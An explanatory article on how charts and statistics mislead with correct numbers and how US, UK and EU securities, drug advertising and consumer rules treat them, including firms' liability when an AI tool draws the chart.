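# Legal rules against misleading charts and statistics, and whether they reach AI outputs

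## What makes a chart misleading, and what does the law have to prove?

A *misleading presentation* is a chart or figure that leads its audience to a false belief about the data behind it, even if every number in it is correct. Sometimes the numbers are wrong, but often they are all correct and the problem is the scale, the period shown or a fact that the designer left out. Darrell Huff's *How to Lie with Statistics* (1954) collected examples from newspapers, and statisticians and designers have collected more since.

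Several bodies of law restrict misleading presentation. Securities rules govern what companies tell investors, and drug advertising rules govern what manufacturers tell doctors and patients. Consumer protection law applies to what sellers tell buyers, and election law covers a small part of what campaigns tell voters. The drafters of these rules had human authors in mind, but AI systems now draw charts and quote statistics for anyone who asks. Whether the rules cover that output depends partly on what makes a chart misleading and partly on what a regulator or claimant must prove under each rule.

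### Two bars

If a chart shows 40% and 44% as two bars on a vertical axis that starts at 38%, the bars rise two and six percentage points above the baseline. The second bar is three times as tall as the first, although its value is only a tenth larger. The labels and axis markings are all correct.

Edward Tufte, an American statistician who writes on information design, proposed a measure of this kind of distortion in 1983. His principle, which datavis.ca's *The Lie Factor* quotes, is that the physical size of a graphic's elements should be directly proportional to the quantities they represent. The lie factor is the size of the effect in the graphic divided by the size of the effect in the data. Tufte's own specimen was a *New York Times* graphic of US fuel-economy standards. The standard went from 18 to 27.5 miles per gallon, a rise of 53%, while the drawn lines grew by 783%, which gives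 a lie factor of 14.8. The two bars do worse:

- effect in the graphic: (6 − 2) / 2 = 200%
- effect in the data: (44 − 40) / 40 = 10%
- lie factor: 200 / 10 = 20

For any pair of bars, the lie factor is A / (A − t), where A is the starting value and t is the point where the axis begins. The second value, here 44%, cancels out. With a starting value of 40%, an axis from zero gives a lie factor of 1, meaning no distortion. An axis from 20% gives 2, from 30% gives 4, and from 39% gives 40. Moving the baseline can therefore produce almost any lie factor without changing the data.

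The arithmetic is disputed. Lebedev (2001), in *Computing Lie Factor by Dividing Percentages*, a post on Tufte's own website, argued for dividing growth multiples instead of percentage changes. If a quantity doubles and the graphic shows it quadrupling, the exaggeration is surely twofold, yet Tufte's method gives 3. On Lebedev's method the two bars score 3 / 1.1, or about 2.7. A reader named Jim Heimer replied that Tufte had invented the measure, so he could define its terms, and he had defined an effect as a percentage change. That settles what "lie factor" means but not how large a distortion is, and anyone writing a numerical limit into a regulation would have to choose between a method that gives 20 and one that gives 2.7 for the same picture.

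A fixed limit would also flag charts that don't mislead. Tufte himself advised designers to "use a baseline that shows the data, not the zero point" in line charts of temperatures or prices, according to Nightingale's *The Lie Factor and the Baseline Paradox*. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) gives examples in which cutting the axis helps readers and others in which it harms them. Starting the axis at zero can also mislead. A *National Review* chart of global temperature did so, which made the warming trend almost invisible.

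A graph that starts at zero has a lie factor of 1, but it can still mislead. In 2012 the National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, objected to a Colgate toothpaste graph that showed only 0 to 30 grams of force on a scale that goes up to 50. NAD found that cutting off the top of the scale exaggerated the difference between the products, according to *Misleading Advertising* by the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell.

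Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019) ran five studies for *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, and 83.5% of participants saw differences as larger when the axis was cut. The effect persisted after the researchers had taught participants about it, and skill at reading graphs did not predict who would resist it. Even PhD students in quantitative fields were susceptible, though slightly less so than those in the humanities when nobody had warned them.

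Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, found a milder effect using a different task. They asked people to make specific judgments about bar charts of monthly profits. Cutting the axis made little or no difference when participants compared or estimated the gap between two bars, because the cut removes the same amount from every bar. It had more effect on judgments of percentage change. For example, if one month's profit rises from 60 to 80 and another's from 40 to 50, the first grows faster, by 33% against 25%. If the axis starts at 30, the drawn bars rise from 30 to 50 and from 10 to 20, so the slower month appears to have doubled. Participants did badly when the cut reversed the order in this way, and about as well as on a full axis when it did not.

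The two results are reasonably consistent, because Yang and colleagues measured how big a difference looked, while Long and Kay measured whether people could work out a quantity when asked. Someone glancing at an advertisement is more like the participants in the Yang studies, and most of the legal tests concern the impression that person gets.

The same two bars could show a company's profit margin in successive years, patients' response rates to an old drug and a new one, customer satisfaction with two brands, or a party's support in two polls. A different body of law would apply to each.

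### Other ways to mislead with correct numbers

A cut axis is the textbook example of a misleading chart, but there are many others. In *Misinformed by Visualization*, Lo, Gupta and colleagues (2022) collected 129,125 images by searching for terms such as "misleading chart". They examined 6,500 of these, found problems in 1,143 visualizations, and sorted the problems into 74 types of issue in 12 categories. Some types, such as a missing title, only confuse the reader, while the rest distort the data. The most common issue was a cut axis.

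An accurately drawn chart can still mislead through its choice of time window. Suppose the profit margin had been 47% the year before it fell to 40%. A chart that begins at 40% shows growth, but one that begins a year earlier shows that the company has not yet recovered. Lo and colleagues classify this as "selective data", along with picking convenient rivals or data points. Selective data ranked tenth among their issues, though their sample contains only charts that somebody had noticed and reported, and a well-chosen window is hard to notice.

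Changes in percentages can also mislead, because they can be described in two ways. A move from 40% to 44% is a rise of four percentage points and also a rise of 10%, and a headline can use either. The two descriptions differ more when the base rate (how common the thing was to begin with) is lower. If a side effect goes from one patient in 10,000 to two, the risk has doubled, but only one more patient in 10,000 is affected. "Doubles the risk" is true but almost useless to a patient who doesn't know the base rate. Maps of raw counts have a related fault, which Lo and colleagues call missing normalization. The places with the most people tend to have the highest counts of whatever is being mapped.

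Then there is the missing margin of error. If 40% and 44% come from two polls of 1,000 randomly chosen people each, the usual 95% margin on the *change* is about 4.3 points:

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 1000 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 1000) ≈ 0.043

The party's four-point gain may therefore not be real. With 10,000 people in each poll, the margin falls to about 1.4 points and the gain is very probably real. The bars look the same in both cases, which is why Lo and colleagues list both hidden uncertainty and hidden population size.

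A well-drawn chart with a full axis can still mislead if the comparison is poor. If the 40% comes from a trial of the old drug in severely ill patients and the 44% from a trial of the new drug in mild cases, the difference may have nothing to do with the drugs.

These faults differ in how easily an outsider can find them. A cut axis is visible in the image, but detecting a conveniently chosen time period or a mismatched comparison requires information the designer left out. For *Is this chart lying to me?*, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 2,604 real charts for testing automatic detection, excluding charts that deceive only in the context of a particular claim. The most frequent fault was a mismatch between the bars and their labels, found in 32% of the charts, followed by 3D effects (14%) and cut axes (9%). Most of the charts came from collections of bad examples,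 so the percentages reflect what people complain about, not how common each fault is in charts generally.

### False or only misleading?

If the 44% was invented, the chart contains a false statement, and nearly every rule on the subject covers false statements. AI systems produce both invented figures and badly drawn charts of correct figures, and the legal difficulty is mostly with the badly drawn charts.

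Some charts print accurate figures beside bars that contradict them. *How to make bad charts in 7 simple rules* (2013), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reproduces a UK Independence Party (UKIP) leaflet in which the nine-point gap between UKIP and the Conservatives looks smaller than the one-point gap between Labour and UKIP. Full Fact observed that the bars bore no relation to the numbers. In *Lying with Bar Graphs*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Katherine Hawley argued that leaflets of this sort are outright lies, even with accurate figures beside the bars. She reasoned that because bar graphs follow a convention about what length means, a bar of the wrong length asserts something false, as a sentence can.

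Her argument is harder to apply to the two bars at 40% and 44%, because their axis is labelled and anyone who reads the labels can interpret the lengths correctly. By her distinction, the chart looks closer to misleading than to lying.

That distinction can decide a case. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a former Chicago alderman had taken three bank loans totalling $219,000 but told debt collectors he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. A federal court convicted him under a false-statement statute. Howe's *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on "false statement" charges* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court unanimously held that the statute does not reach statements that are misleading but true, since "false and misleading are two different things". The justices added that some context is relevant to whether a statement is false, and sent the case back for the lower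 courts to consider it. So a lawyer could still try Hawley's argument about an unlabelled or wildly disproportionate bar. The argument is unlikely to succeed against a chart with a labelled axis unless the rule also contains "misleading" or a similar word.

### What a legal rule may require

Rules against misleading presentation draw on a common stock of seven elements, though no rule has to use all of them.

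There must first be a statement, in words or in a picture. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors sued a company that had never discussed a shipping-fuel regulation that threatened its storage business. The US Supreme Court distinguished a pure omission, or silence, from a *half-truth*, a true statement that misleads because it leaves out something needed to understand it. It held that the rule at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A chart with a convenient time window may well be a half-truth, whereas publishing no chart at all is a pure omission.

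*A misleading net impression.* The law judges a communication by its *net impression*, the message a reasonable reader takes from the whole, instead of judging each part alone. In its policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983), the main federal consumer protection agency, said it would examine "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate text may not correct a false headline, and if reasonable people could take a claim in two ways, one of them false, the seller is responsible for the false one. The FTC also considers the audience, so it would judge a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know.

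*Materiality* requires that the misleading point be likely to matter to the audience's decision. The FTC presumes materiality for express claims and for claims about a product's central characteristics, such as cost, safety or efficacy. The two bars would probably meet this requirement if they showed a drug's response rate, but might not if they showed something trivial.

Some rules require proof of a state of mind called *scienter*, which is intent to deceive or recklessness about deceiving, and others do not. This matters for charts because many misleading ones are made honestly. Lo and colleagues found designers who had to use data in uneven age groups and added visual cues to warn readers, but still misled people.

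Most of these rules apply only in certain settings, such as selling securities or goods. In the United States, *commercial speech* (speech that proposes a sale or promotes a product) gets less constitutional protection than political speech, so legislators have more room to regulate an advertiser's chart than a political campaign's.

A rule needs a responsible speaker, meaning a person or company to hold liable. *Attribution* is the legal step of treating an AI output as the statement of a particular person or company. It may be the hardest element to establish when software drew the chart on request.

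*Harm or reliance.* Reliance means that the audience acted on the misleading statement, and harm means that someone suffered a loss because of it. Private claimants usually have to prove these, but public agencies often do not. The FTC tests whether a practice is likely to mislead, without needing proof that it deceived anyone. It regards injury and materiality as "different names for the same concept".

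Securities fraud requires the most proof. Rule 10b-5 (*Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, eCFR) forbids untrue statements and misleading omissions of material fact in connection with buying or selling a security. In *IBEW Local Union No. 58 v. Royal Bank of Scotland* (2015), a federal appeals court listed six things an investor suing under the rule must prove: a material misrepresentation or omission, scienter (a wrongful state of mind), a connection with a purchase or sale, reliance, economic loss, and a causal link between the misstatement and the loss. Reliance is easier to prove than it sounds, because *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) allowed courts to presume that people who trade at a market price rely on the public information reflected in it. The Supreme Court declined to abandon that presumption in *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund* (2014).

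US drug law requires much less proof about state of mind. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act against a manufacturer's misleading prescription drug advertisement without showing intent or finding a patient who believed it. British election law is the narrowest of the four. It punishes false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, and Hawley knew of no other special restriction on the content of election materials. The law would not cover the two bars showing a party's support in two polls.

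The table takes one leading rule from each body of law.

| Element | Securities: US Rule 10b-5 | Drug advertising: US rules on prescription drugs | Consumer protection: US FTC Act | Elections: UK offence of false statements about candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Untrue statement or half-truth; silence is not enough | Advertisement or labelling, including the material facts it leaves out | Representation, omission or practice | Statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct |
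| Misleading net impression | Enough, even if each figure is true | Enough | Enough | Not enough; the statement must be false |
| Materiality | Required | Required for omitted facts | Required; the FTC often presumes it | No separate test |
| State of mind | Scienter | None for a basic violation | None | Reasonable belief that the statement was true is a defence |
| Setting | Purchase or sale of a security | Promotion of a prescription drug | Trade or commerce | Before or during an election, with the aim of affecting the result |
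| Responsible speaker | Any person who makes the statement | Manufacturer, packer or distributor | Seller or advertiser | Any person |
| Harm or reliance | Reliance and loss in private suits; neither in cases the regulator brings | Neither | Likely injury, which follows from materiality | Neither |

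## What do securities rules say about charts and performance figures?

Before a company sells shares to the US public, it normally files a registration statement with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part of the filing is the prospectus, which describes the company and the offer. Many prospectuses contain charts, and securities law is unusual in having a rule about how to draw them.

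### Rules that name charts

The August 2026 text of Rule 421(d), reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Presentation of information in prospectuses*, includes the sentence "You must draw the graphs and charts to scale." It also requires charts to be consistent with the financial statements. The paragraph deals mostly with plain English on the cover and in the summary and risk factors, but its design instructions extend to the other sections of a prospectus.

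The rule doesn't define "to scale". On a loose reading, a chart is to scale if every percentage point takes up the same length on the axis. The two bars at 40% and 44% pass that test even though their axis starts at 38%. On a stricter reading, a bar's length must be proportional to its number, and the bars fail because the 44% bar is three times as long as the 40% bar. The stricter reading suits bars, because people compare them by length. A company that preferred the loose reading would still have to comply with the paragraph's last sentence, under which any information provided "must not be misleading".

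Most enforcement happens before shares are sold. SEC staff review many registration statements and send comments, and the Federal Register (1998) release that introduced the plain English rule also amended Rule 461. Under Rule 461, the SEC can refuse to bring forward the date on which sales may begin if the company has made no genuine effort to comply with the plain English rule. A company that wants to sell shares soon will therefore usually redraw a chart that the staff object to. Investors can't sue over Rule 421 alone and have to use the liability provisions described below. The framework may change, since the SEC proposed broad reforms of registered offerings and company reporting in 2026 (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

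When a printed document contains a chart that the electronic filing omits, Rule 304 of Regulation S-T, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Graphic, image, audio and video material*, requires the electronic version to include a "fair and accurate" description, table or transcript of the omitted material. For the two bars, a table reading 40% and 44% would be enough. Online readers would then see the same numbers as print readers, without the distortion. Under staff guidance in the SEC's *Regulation S-T*, filers also may not put text or tables that users need to search, such as financial statements, into an image file.

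Charts of adjusted figures get much more attention. US companies report under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), but many also publish "non-GAAP" measures, such as a profit figure that leaves out restructuring costs. Under Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, a company that presents such a measure must give equal or greater prominence to the most directly comparable GAAP measure. The SEC staff's examples of breaches, reprinted in Deloitte's *Presentation of Equal or Greater Prominence*, include a chart of a non-GAAP measure without an equally prominent chart of the GAAP one, and a ratio calculated from a non-GAAP measure without the equivalent GAAP ratio.

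A company whose adjusted margin rose from 40% to 44% while its official margin slipped from 31% to 29% would breach the requirement by charting only the adjusted margin, even if the axis started at zero. The staff don't have to show that anyone formed a false belief. Matching charts of both margins would satisfy the requirement even if they shared the same badly cut axis, because its purpose is to stop companies from choosing the flattering measure. Other rules cover distortion in how a chart is drawn.

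In 2003 the SEC adopted the prominence requirement as proposed, and Hogan Lovells found no sign that it had caused debate. Deloitte describes the SEC staff's answer on prominence as a leading source of SEC comments on non-GAAP measures. In 2018 the SEC brought a case on prominence alone against the home-security company ADT, which had put adjusted profits ahead of net losses in its press releases, and ADT paid $100,000.

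The staff's answers are guidance, last updated in December 2022 according to SEC's *Corporation Finance Interpretations (CFIs)*, and their legal force is open to argument. A commentary on JD Supra pointed out that Item 10(e) requires equal prominence but doesn't require the GAAP figure to come first, and that the SEC does not regard the answers as rules. A court could therefore reject one of the staff's examples, though few companies want to test this. The prominence requirement covers only documents filed with the SEC and earnings releases furnished to it. A chart on a slide or a website has to meet the lighter Regulation G, which requires a reconciliation to the GAAP figure and forbids misleading use of the adjusted one.

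In the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority similarly tells companies not to give adjusted measures more prominence than the figures in their financial statements. Its guidelines have been in force since 2016.

### Performance figures

Charts of investment returns can mislead in a different way, because whoever prepares one can choose when it starts, whether it includes fees, what to compare it with, and whether the investment is real or hypothetical. Some securities rules address these choices by listing things that might mislead, and others prescribe what a firm must show.

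Rule 156 covers sales literature for mutual funds and other investment companies. According to the text on FindLaw, whether a statement misleads depends on its context, and the rule lists factors to weigh. A portrayal of past growth could mislead if it gives an unjustified impression of the net result or implies that past gains will recur. An "incompletely explained" comparison with an index could also mislead. For example, a chart that shows a bond fund's line above a cash benchmark could easily mislead if it doesn't mention the fund's extra risk.

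Rule 34b-1, also on FindLaw, prescribes data that fund sales literature must include. Literature that lacks the data counts as omitting a necessary fact, whatever impression it gives. For most funds that show performance, the data include average annual returns over one, five and ten years, calculated by a standard formula. A fund can still show its best three years, but it must show the standard periods too. Since 2006, brokers have also had to include the fund's maximum sales charge in this material, according to a notice from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokerage firms.

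Investment advisers, who manage money or recommend investments for a fee, have their own rule. The SEC's Marketing Rule, in force since 2021 with compliance required from November 2022, bars advertisements that are likely to cause a misleading inference, and performance periods chosen in a way that is not "fair and balanced". It adds specific requirements:

- An adviser that shows gross performance, before fees, must also show net performance with at least equal prominence, over the same period and by the same method.
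- Except for private funds, results must cover one, five and ten years, or the portfolio's whole life if that is shorter, and must run at least to the end of the last calendar year.
- For *hypothetical performance*, meaning results that no actual portfolio achieved, the adviser must have policies to ensure that the figures suit the audience's finances and goals, and must explain the assumptions and risks.

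The gap between gross and net returns widens with time. If a portfolio earns 8% a year before fees, $10,000 grows to about $21,600 in ten years. After an annual fee of 1.5 percentage points, the investor has about $18,800. A chart showing only the gross line would be accurate about gross returns but would overstate the investor's gain by almost a third.

An early case under the rule shows why the time window needs regulating. In 2023 the SEC charged Titan Global Capital Management, an adviser that had advertised annualised returns of up to 2,700% on a crypto strategy. This hypothetical figure assumed that the strategy's first three weeks would repeat for a whole year. Even a gain of about 21% in three weeks, compounded over the 17.3 three-week periods in a year, gives 1.21^17.3 ≈ 27 times the original money, or a gain of roughly 2,600%. Titan paid more than $1 million in penalties and repayments.

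SEC staff have since relaxed some of the detailed requirements. In March 2025 they accepted that an adviser may show the gross return of one investment from a portfolio without its net return, provided that the figure is labelled as gross and the whole portfolio's gross and net returns appear at least as prominently. In January 2026 they addressed which fee to deduct. A footnote to the original release had seemed to require advisers to deduct an assumed "model" fee whenever new clients would pay more than past clients had. Dechert and K&L Gates' *New Year, New Marketing Rule FAQs* both read the new answer as removing any automatic requirement, so that an adviser may explain the difference in other ways if the result does not mislead. These changes rely more on judgment than on a fixed method, which gives advisers more freedom and makes it somewhat harder to prove that a chart is misleading.

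FINRA Rule 2210 requires brokerage firms' communications to be fair and balanced and prohibits false, exaggerated or misleading claims. A firm may not put information in a footnote if that would stop an investor from understanding the communication. Product comparisons intended for retail investors must disclose material differences between the products, including cost and risk. The rule has also long barred firms from predicting performance, with exceptions that FINRA has sought to widen since 2023.

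British and European rules are stricter about the period a firm must show. The EU's regulation on investment firms requires a firm that shows past performance to cover at least the previous five years, or the product's whole life if that is shorter, in complete 12-month periods. The 12-month rule prevents a firm from starting its chart at the bottom of a crash in March and ending it at a peak in November. Past performance must carry a warning and can't be the most prominent feature of the communication. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has very similar rules in its Conduct of Business Sourcebook, on top of a general duty to make communications "fair, clear and not misleading".

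A 2010 EU regulation required the short information document for retail funds to include a bar chart of up to ten years' annual returns, and specified how to draw it. The vertical scale had to be linear, the horizontal axis had to sit at 0%, and each bar had to show its value. The scale also could not compress the bars so much that readers could hardly see the differences. This rule can be far more precise than "to scale" because it covers a single type of chart with a natural zero, but it would not work for a chart of a share price over one day.

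### The fraud rules

The general anti-fraud provisions apply to charts that no specific rule mentions, and they also determine who can recover money. They differ mainly in the state of mind a claimant must prove.

| Provision | Who can use it | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | SEC and investors who bought or sold | Scienter |
| Securities Act section 17(a)(1) | SEC | Scienter |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | SEC | Negligence |
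| Section 11, against the issuer | Buyers of the registered shares | None |
| Section 11, against directors and underwriters | Buyers of the registered shares | None to prove, but reasonable care is a defence |
| Marketing Rule for advisers | SEC | Negligence |

Section 17(a) forbids fraud in the offer or sale of securities, and the Supreme Court interpreted its three parts separately in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980). Section 11 lets buyers sue over a registration statement that contains a material untruth or omission. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Court described the issuer's liability under section 11 as virtually absolute, even for innocent mistakes. It explained that Rule 10b-5 is narrower because it punishes fraud, while section 11 holds a company responsible for the document it uses to sell shares.

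Scienter is hard to plead in private suits under Rule 10b-5. Since 1995 Congress has required investors to plead facts that raise a "strong inference" of it. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Most cut axes have a possible innocent explanation, such as a default setting in a spreadsheet program.

The provisions also treat omissions differently. Under *Macquarie*, a company's silence does not violate Rule 10b-5, even if SEC rules on annual and quarterly reports required it to disclose the information. The Court contrasted this with section 11, which expressly covers leaving out a fact that SEC rules require in a registration statement. If a chart of margins leaves out a bad year, an investor suing under Rule 10b-5 has to argue that the chart itself was misleading, while under section 11 it may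 be enough that a rule required the missing fact to be included.

Every provision in the table requires materiality. Under the Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The Court has refused to set a numerical threshold. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a maker of cold remedies argued that reports of users losing their sense of smell could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The justices unanimously disagreed, since investors and doctors act on weaker evidence than that. In a 1999 bulletin on materiality in accounts, SEC staff similarly rejected sole reliance on a 5% rule of thumb and noted that a small error may matter if it "masks a change in earnings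 or other trends".

US law protects a company's forward-looking statements from private suits if the company attaches meaningful cautionary language, so a chart of next year's expected margin is harder to challenge in court than a chart of last year's actual margin. This protection does not cover initial public offerings.

### Distorted graphs in annual reports

Rule 421 applies to prospectuses. Companies have historically had more freedom over the graphs in the glossy annual reports they send to shareholders, and accounting researchers have measured how accurate those graphs are. Vivien Beattie and Michael Jones published the best-known counts in Britain. Their 1992 study covered the annual reports of 240 large UK companies. Of these companies, 79% used graphs, and 65% graphed at least one key financial variable (sales, profit, earnings per share or dividends). About 30% of the graphs of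 key variables were materially distorted, and on average the graphs exaggerated the trend by around 11%. Companies were more likely to graph key variables when their results were good.

They measured distortion with the graph discrepancy index, which Taylor and Anderson proposed in 1986. It is the lie factor minus one, written as a percentage, so a graph that shows a 10% rise as a 20% rise scores 100%. The average distortion in British reports looks mild on this scale, while the two bars score 1,900%.

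Beattie and Jones later followed 137 British companies over five years and, in 2001, compared 300 companies across six countries. An experiment they published in 2002 is more useful to a lawyer. They showed people graphs with different degrees of distortion and concluded that companies should keep distortion below 10% to avoid affecting readers' perceptions. The law could adopt that figure as a limit, but it would be strict. By the formula A / (A − t) from the two-bars example, a starting value of 40% reaches a 10% discrepancy when the axis begins at about 3.6%, so the limit would ban nearly every cut axis on a bar chart.

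These figures are old. Companies now publish most results online and draw the charts with software. In 2015, Falschlunger and colleagues looked for the same practices of selection and distortion in the reports of Europe's largest companies. Such counts measure the geometry of charts, so they are weak evidence of how often charts deceived investors who also had the accounts.

### The two bars in a prospectus

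Suppose a company going public prints the two bars in its prospectus, with the axis starting at 38%, to show that its operating margin rose from 40% to 44%. Suppose too that the margin was 47% the year before.

The SEC's reviewers could object at once under Rule 421(d) because the bars are not to scale or because they mislead. If the margin is an adjusted figure, they could also demand an equally prominent chart of the official figure. The reviewers would not have to prove intent, materiality or loss, and the company could easily meet their objections by redrawing the chart.

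After the shares are on sale, the company has stronger defenses. The chart's axis is labeled, and the prospectus normally contains three years of income statements, or two for smaller and younger companies. With three years of statements, an investor could work out the missing 47%. Courts also read a prospectus as a whole. A federal appeals court did so in *DeMaria v. Andersen* (2003), when it upheld the dismissal of a case in which investors complained about a bar graph in an internet company's printed prospectus.

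The case law assumes that a reasonable investor will check a chart against the accounts and correct the first impression, but participants in the Yang studies, described earlier, overestimated differences even after the researchers had taught them about cut axes. A claimant would do better to challenge the missing year than the cut axis. "Margins are rising" is a half-truth if they are still below their level of two years ago, and the omission masks a trend, which is the situation the SEC's bulletin describes. The argument is stronger still if the prospectus gives only two years of accounts, because the investor then has nowhere to find the 47% figure.

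If a court found the chart materially misleading, the outcome would depend on which provision the claim used. A buyer suing under section 11 would not need to show that anyone at the company meant harm. Someone who paid $20 for a share worth $14 when the suit began could claim up to $6, minus any part of the fall that the company could prove had another cause. If the price had risen, the buyer could recover nothing. The SEC could bring a case under section 17(a)(2) by showing carelessness. A claim under Rule 10b-5 would probably fail unless an email or a discarded draft showed that somebody had chosen the axis or the starting year to deceive.

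### When a firm's AI tool draws the chart

None of these provisions depends on whether a person or an AI system produced the chart or figure. If the company's finance team asks an AI system for a margin chart and pastes it into the prospectus, the issuer's liability under section 11 is the same as if an employee had drawn it. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, issued a statement on AI in financial reporting on 3 December 2026. Its title, as given in Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), includes the phrase "The Guiding Principles Still Hold". According to a Chinese news summary, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), Hohl's main point was that management stays responsible for the accuracy of the financial statements and for internal controls, and cannot shift that responsibility to a technology vendor.

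In Regulatory Notice 24-09, of June 2024, FINRA reminded brokerage firms that its rules are technologically neutral and apply when a firm uses generative AI. Under its separate guidance on advertising, a firm is responsible for its communications whether a person or an AI tool produces them, and the content standards of Rule 2210 cover a chatbot's messages to customers. So if a firm's AI assistant charts a fund's returns from a flattering starting date, or leaves out the sales charge, the firm has broken the rule even if nobody there saw the chart. It is harder to say who legally "makes" such a statement under Rule 10b-5, because the Supreme Court has defined the maker narrowly.

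When an AI tool draws a chart, the supervision requirements differ more than the content requirements. FINRA defines a retail communication as one that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, and a senior employee must normally approve it before the firm uses it. Messages to 25 or fewer are correspondence, which firms may review afterwards and by sample. A chart that an AI tool draws for one customer will often be correspondence, so a system may draw 10,000 slightly different charts in a week without any of them needing approval in advance.

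The Marketing Rule for advisers has a similar gap. Its definition of an advertisement mostly covers communications to more than one person. An adviser's message to one person can count if it includes hypothetical performance, but not if the person asked for that information without being prompted by the adviser. A client who types "show me how this strategy would have done since 2015" has arguably made such a request. The adviser would still owe the client a fiduciary duty, and the SEC could still bring a fraud case, but the requirements to show net returns and results over fixed periods might not apply to the chart. Much would depend on whether the SEC treated thousands of near-identical answers as one communication to many people, as it has treated bulk emails that are only nominally personal.

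When an AI tool shows a customer a chart seconds after a request, no one can review the chart first, as they could for a brochure, so firms have to build the checks into the tool. Human review is still the usual advice. Misra (2026) recommends adding it to AI outputs in *5 acute AI compliance risks advisors face*, and Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA wants firms to tighten their controls on AI going into 2027. Prescriptive rules are much easier to build into a tool than general ones. A programmer can make software attach one-, five- and ten-year returns, deduct fees and start every bar at zero, but can't write code for "fair and balanced". For that standard, a firm has to test samples of the output and have people judge them.

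Test results could also affect a firm's liability. If a broker's tests show that its tool regularly truncates axes or picks flattering periods, and the broker keeps using the tool unchanged, a regulator has evidence of recklessness that a single badly drawn chart would never provide. This gives firms an incentive to test less, although FINRA can enforce Rule 2210 without proving intent and can treat poor supervision as a violation in itself. These rules apply only to firms that securities regulators oversee, so an investor who asks a general-purpose chatbot the same question may get the same chart without the protection of FINRA's rules.

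## What do drug advertising rules say about graphs and statistics?

The US regulation on prescription drug advertising lists a series of statistical faults, from unlabelled axes to improperly pooled trials, whereas securities law has one sentence about drawing charts to scale. The regulation goes back to a 1962 statute that Congress passed after the thalidomide disaster and that gave the FDA control over these advertisements.

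Section 202.1 of the FDA's *21 CFR Part 202* lists faults in drug advertisements in two paragraphs. An advertisement with a fault listed in paragraph (e)(6) is misleading unless the FDA has waived that item for the advertisement. If the fault is listed in paragraph (e)(7), the advertisement *may* be misleading, and the FDA has to use the rest of its content to show that it is.

### The statistical faults

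Paragraph (e)(7)(iv) covers tables and graphs that "distort or misrepresent the relationships, trends, differences, or changes" among the things studied. Its one example is a graph that misleads because its axes have no labels. If the two bars at 40% and 44% showed the share of patients who responded to an old drug and a new one, the example wouldn't fit, because their axis has labels. But the bars would surely misrepresent a difference, because they make a response rate that is one-tenth higher look three times as high. Paragraph (e)(6)(xviii) also forbids misleading "pictorial or other graphic matter", which would put the same chart on the stricter list.

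If the 40% and 44% figures come from separate trials, the FDA has a stronger objection than the chart's axis. Paragraph (e)(6)(ii) forbids a company to suggest that its drug is better than another unless substantial evidence or clinical experience has shown that it is, and two separate trials rarely show that.

The other items concern the analysis behind a figure, which a reader can seldom check from the page.

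A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. With enough patients, even a trivial difference is significant. Suppose a trial with 20,000 patients in each group finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by half a point more than a placebo, which no patient would notice. If readings vary between patients with a standard deviation of 15 points, the p-value is about 0.001. Paragraph (e)(7)(ii) covers companies that use statistical significance to support a claim without demonstrated clinical significance. According to Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026), the FDA raised a similar objection in May 2026 to a television advertisement for the leukaemia drug Brukinsa, which compared rates of an irregular heartbeat with those on a rival drug. The difference met the trial's significance criteria, but the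 FDA said the trial was too weak to establish a clinically meaningful difference.

The same item covers a company that quotes an average but "fails to reveal the range of variations" around it. For example, patients who lose 5 kg on average may include some who lost 15 kg and some who gained weight. The text doesn't specify whether the company must show the spread between patients or the margin of error on the average, which are different numbers.

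*Pooled trials.* Paragraph (e)(6)(xiv) forbids statistics that a company has pooled from "insignificant or dissimilar studies" in a way that makes them look valid or large when they aren't. Pooling can even reverse a result:

| | New drug | Old drug |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in mild cases | 160 of 200 responded (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Trial in severe cases | 10 of 50 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Pooled | 170 of 250 (68%) | 105 of 250 (42%) |

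The new drug does worse in both trials but much better when the trials are pooled, because most of the patients who took it had mild disease. A bar chart of 68% against 42% would have correct numbers and an undistorted axis.

Under paragraph (e)(6)(xv), a company may not wrongly use a finding of "no significant difference" to claim that two drugs are equivalent. Suppose 60% of 50 patients respond to one drug and 50% of 50 patients respond to another. The margin of error on the ten-point gap is about 19 points, so the first drug's true response rate could be anywhere from nine points lower to 29 points higher than the second's. The difference is not statistically significant, but the trial doesn't show that the drugs are equal.

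*Retrospective analysis.* Paragraph (e)(7)(iii) covers statistical analysis "on a retrospective basis" that produces findings the study doesn't soundly support. If a company tests a useless drug on 20 independent subgroups at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If an advertisement reports only that "significant" subgroup, readers can't tell that the company tested 19 others.

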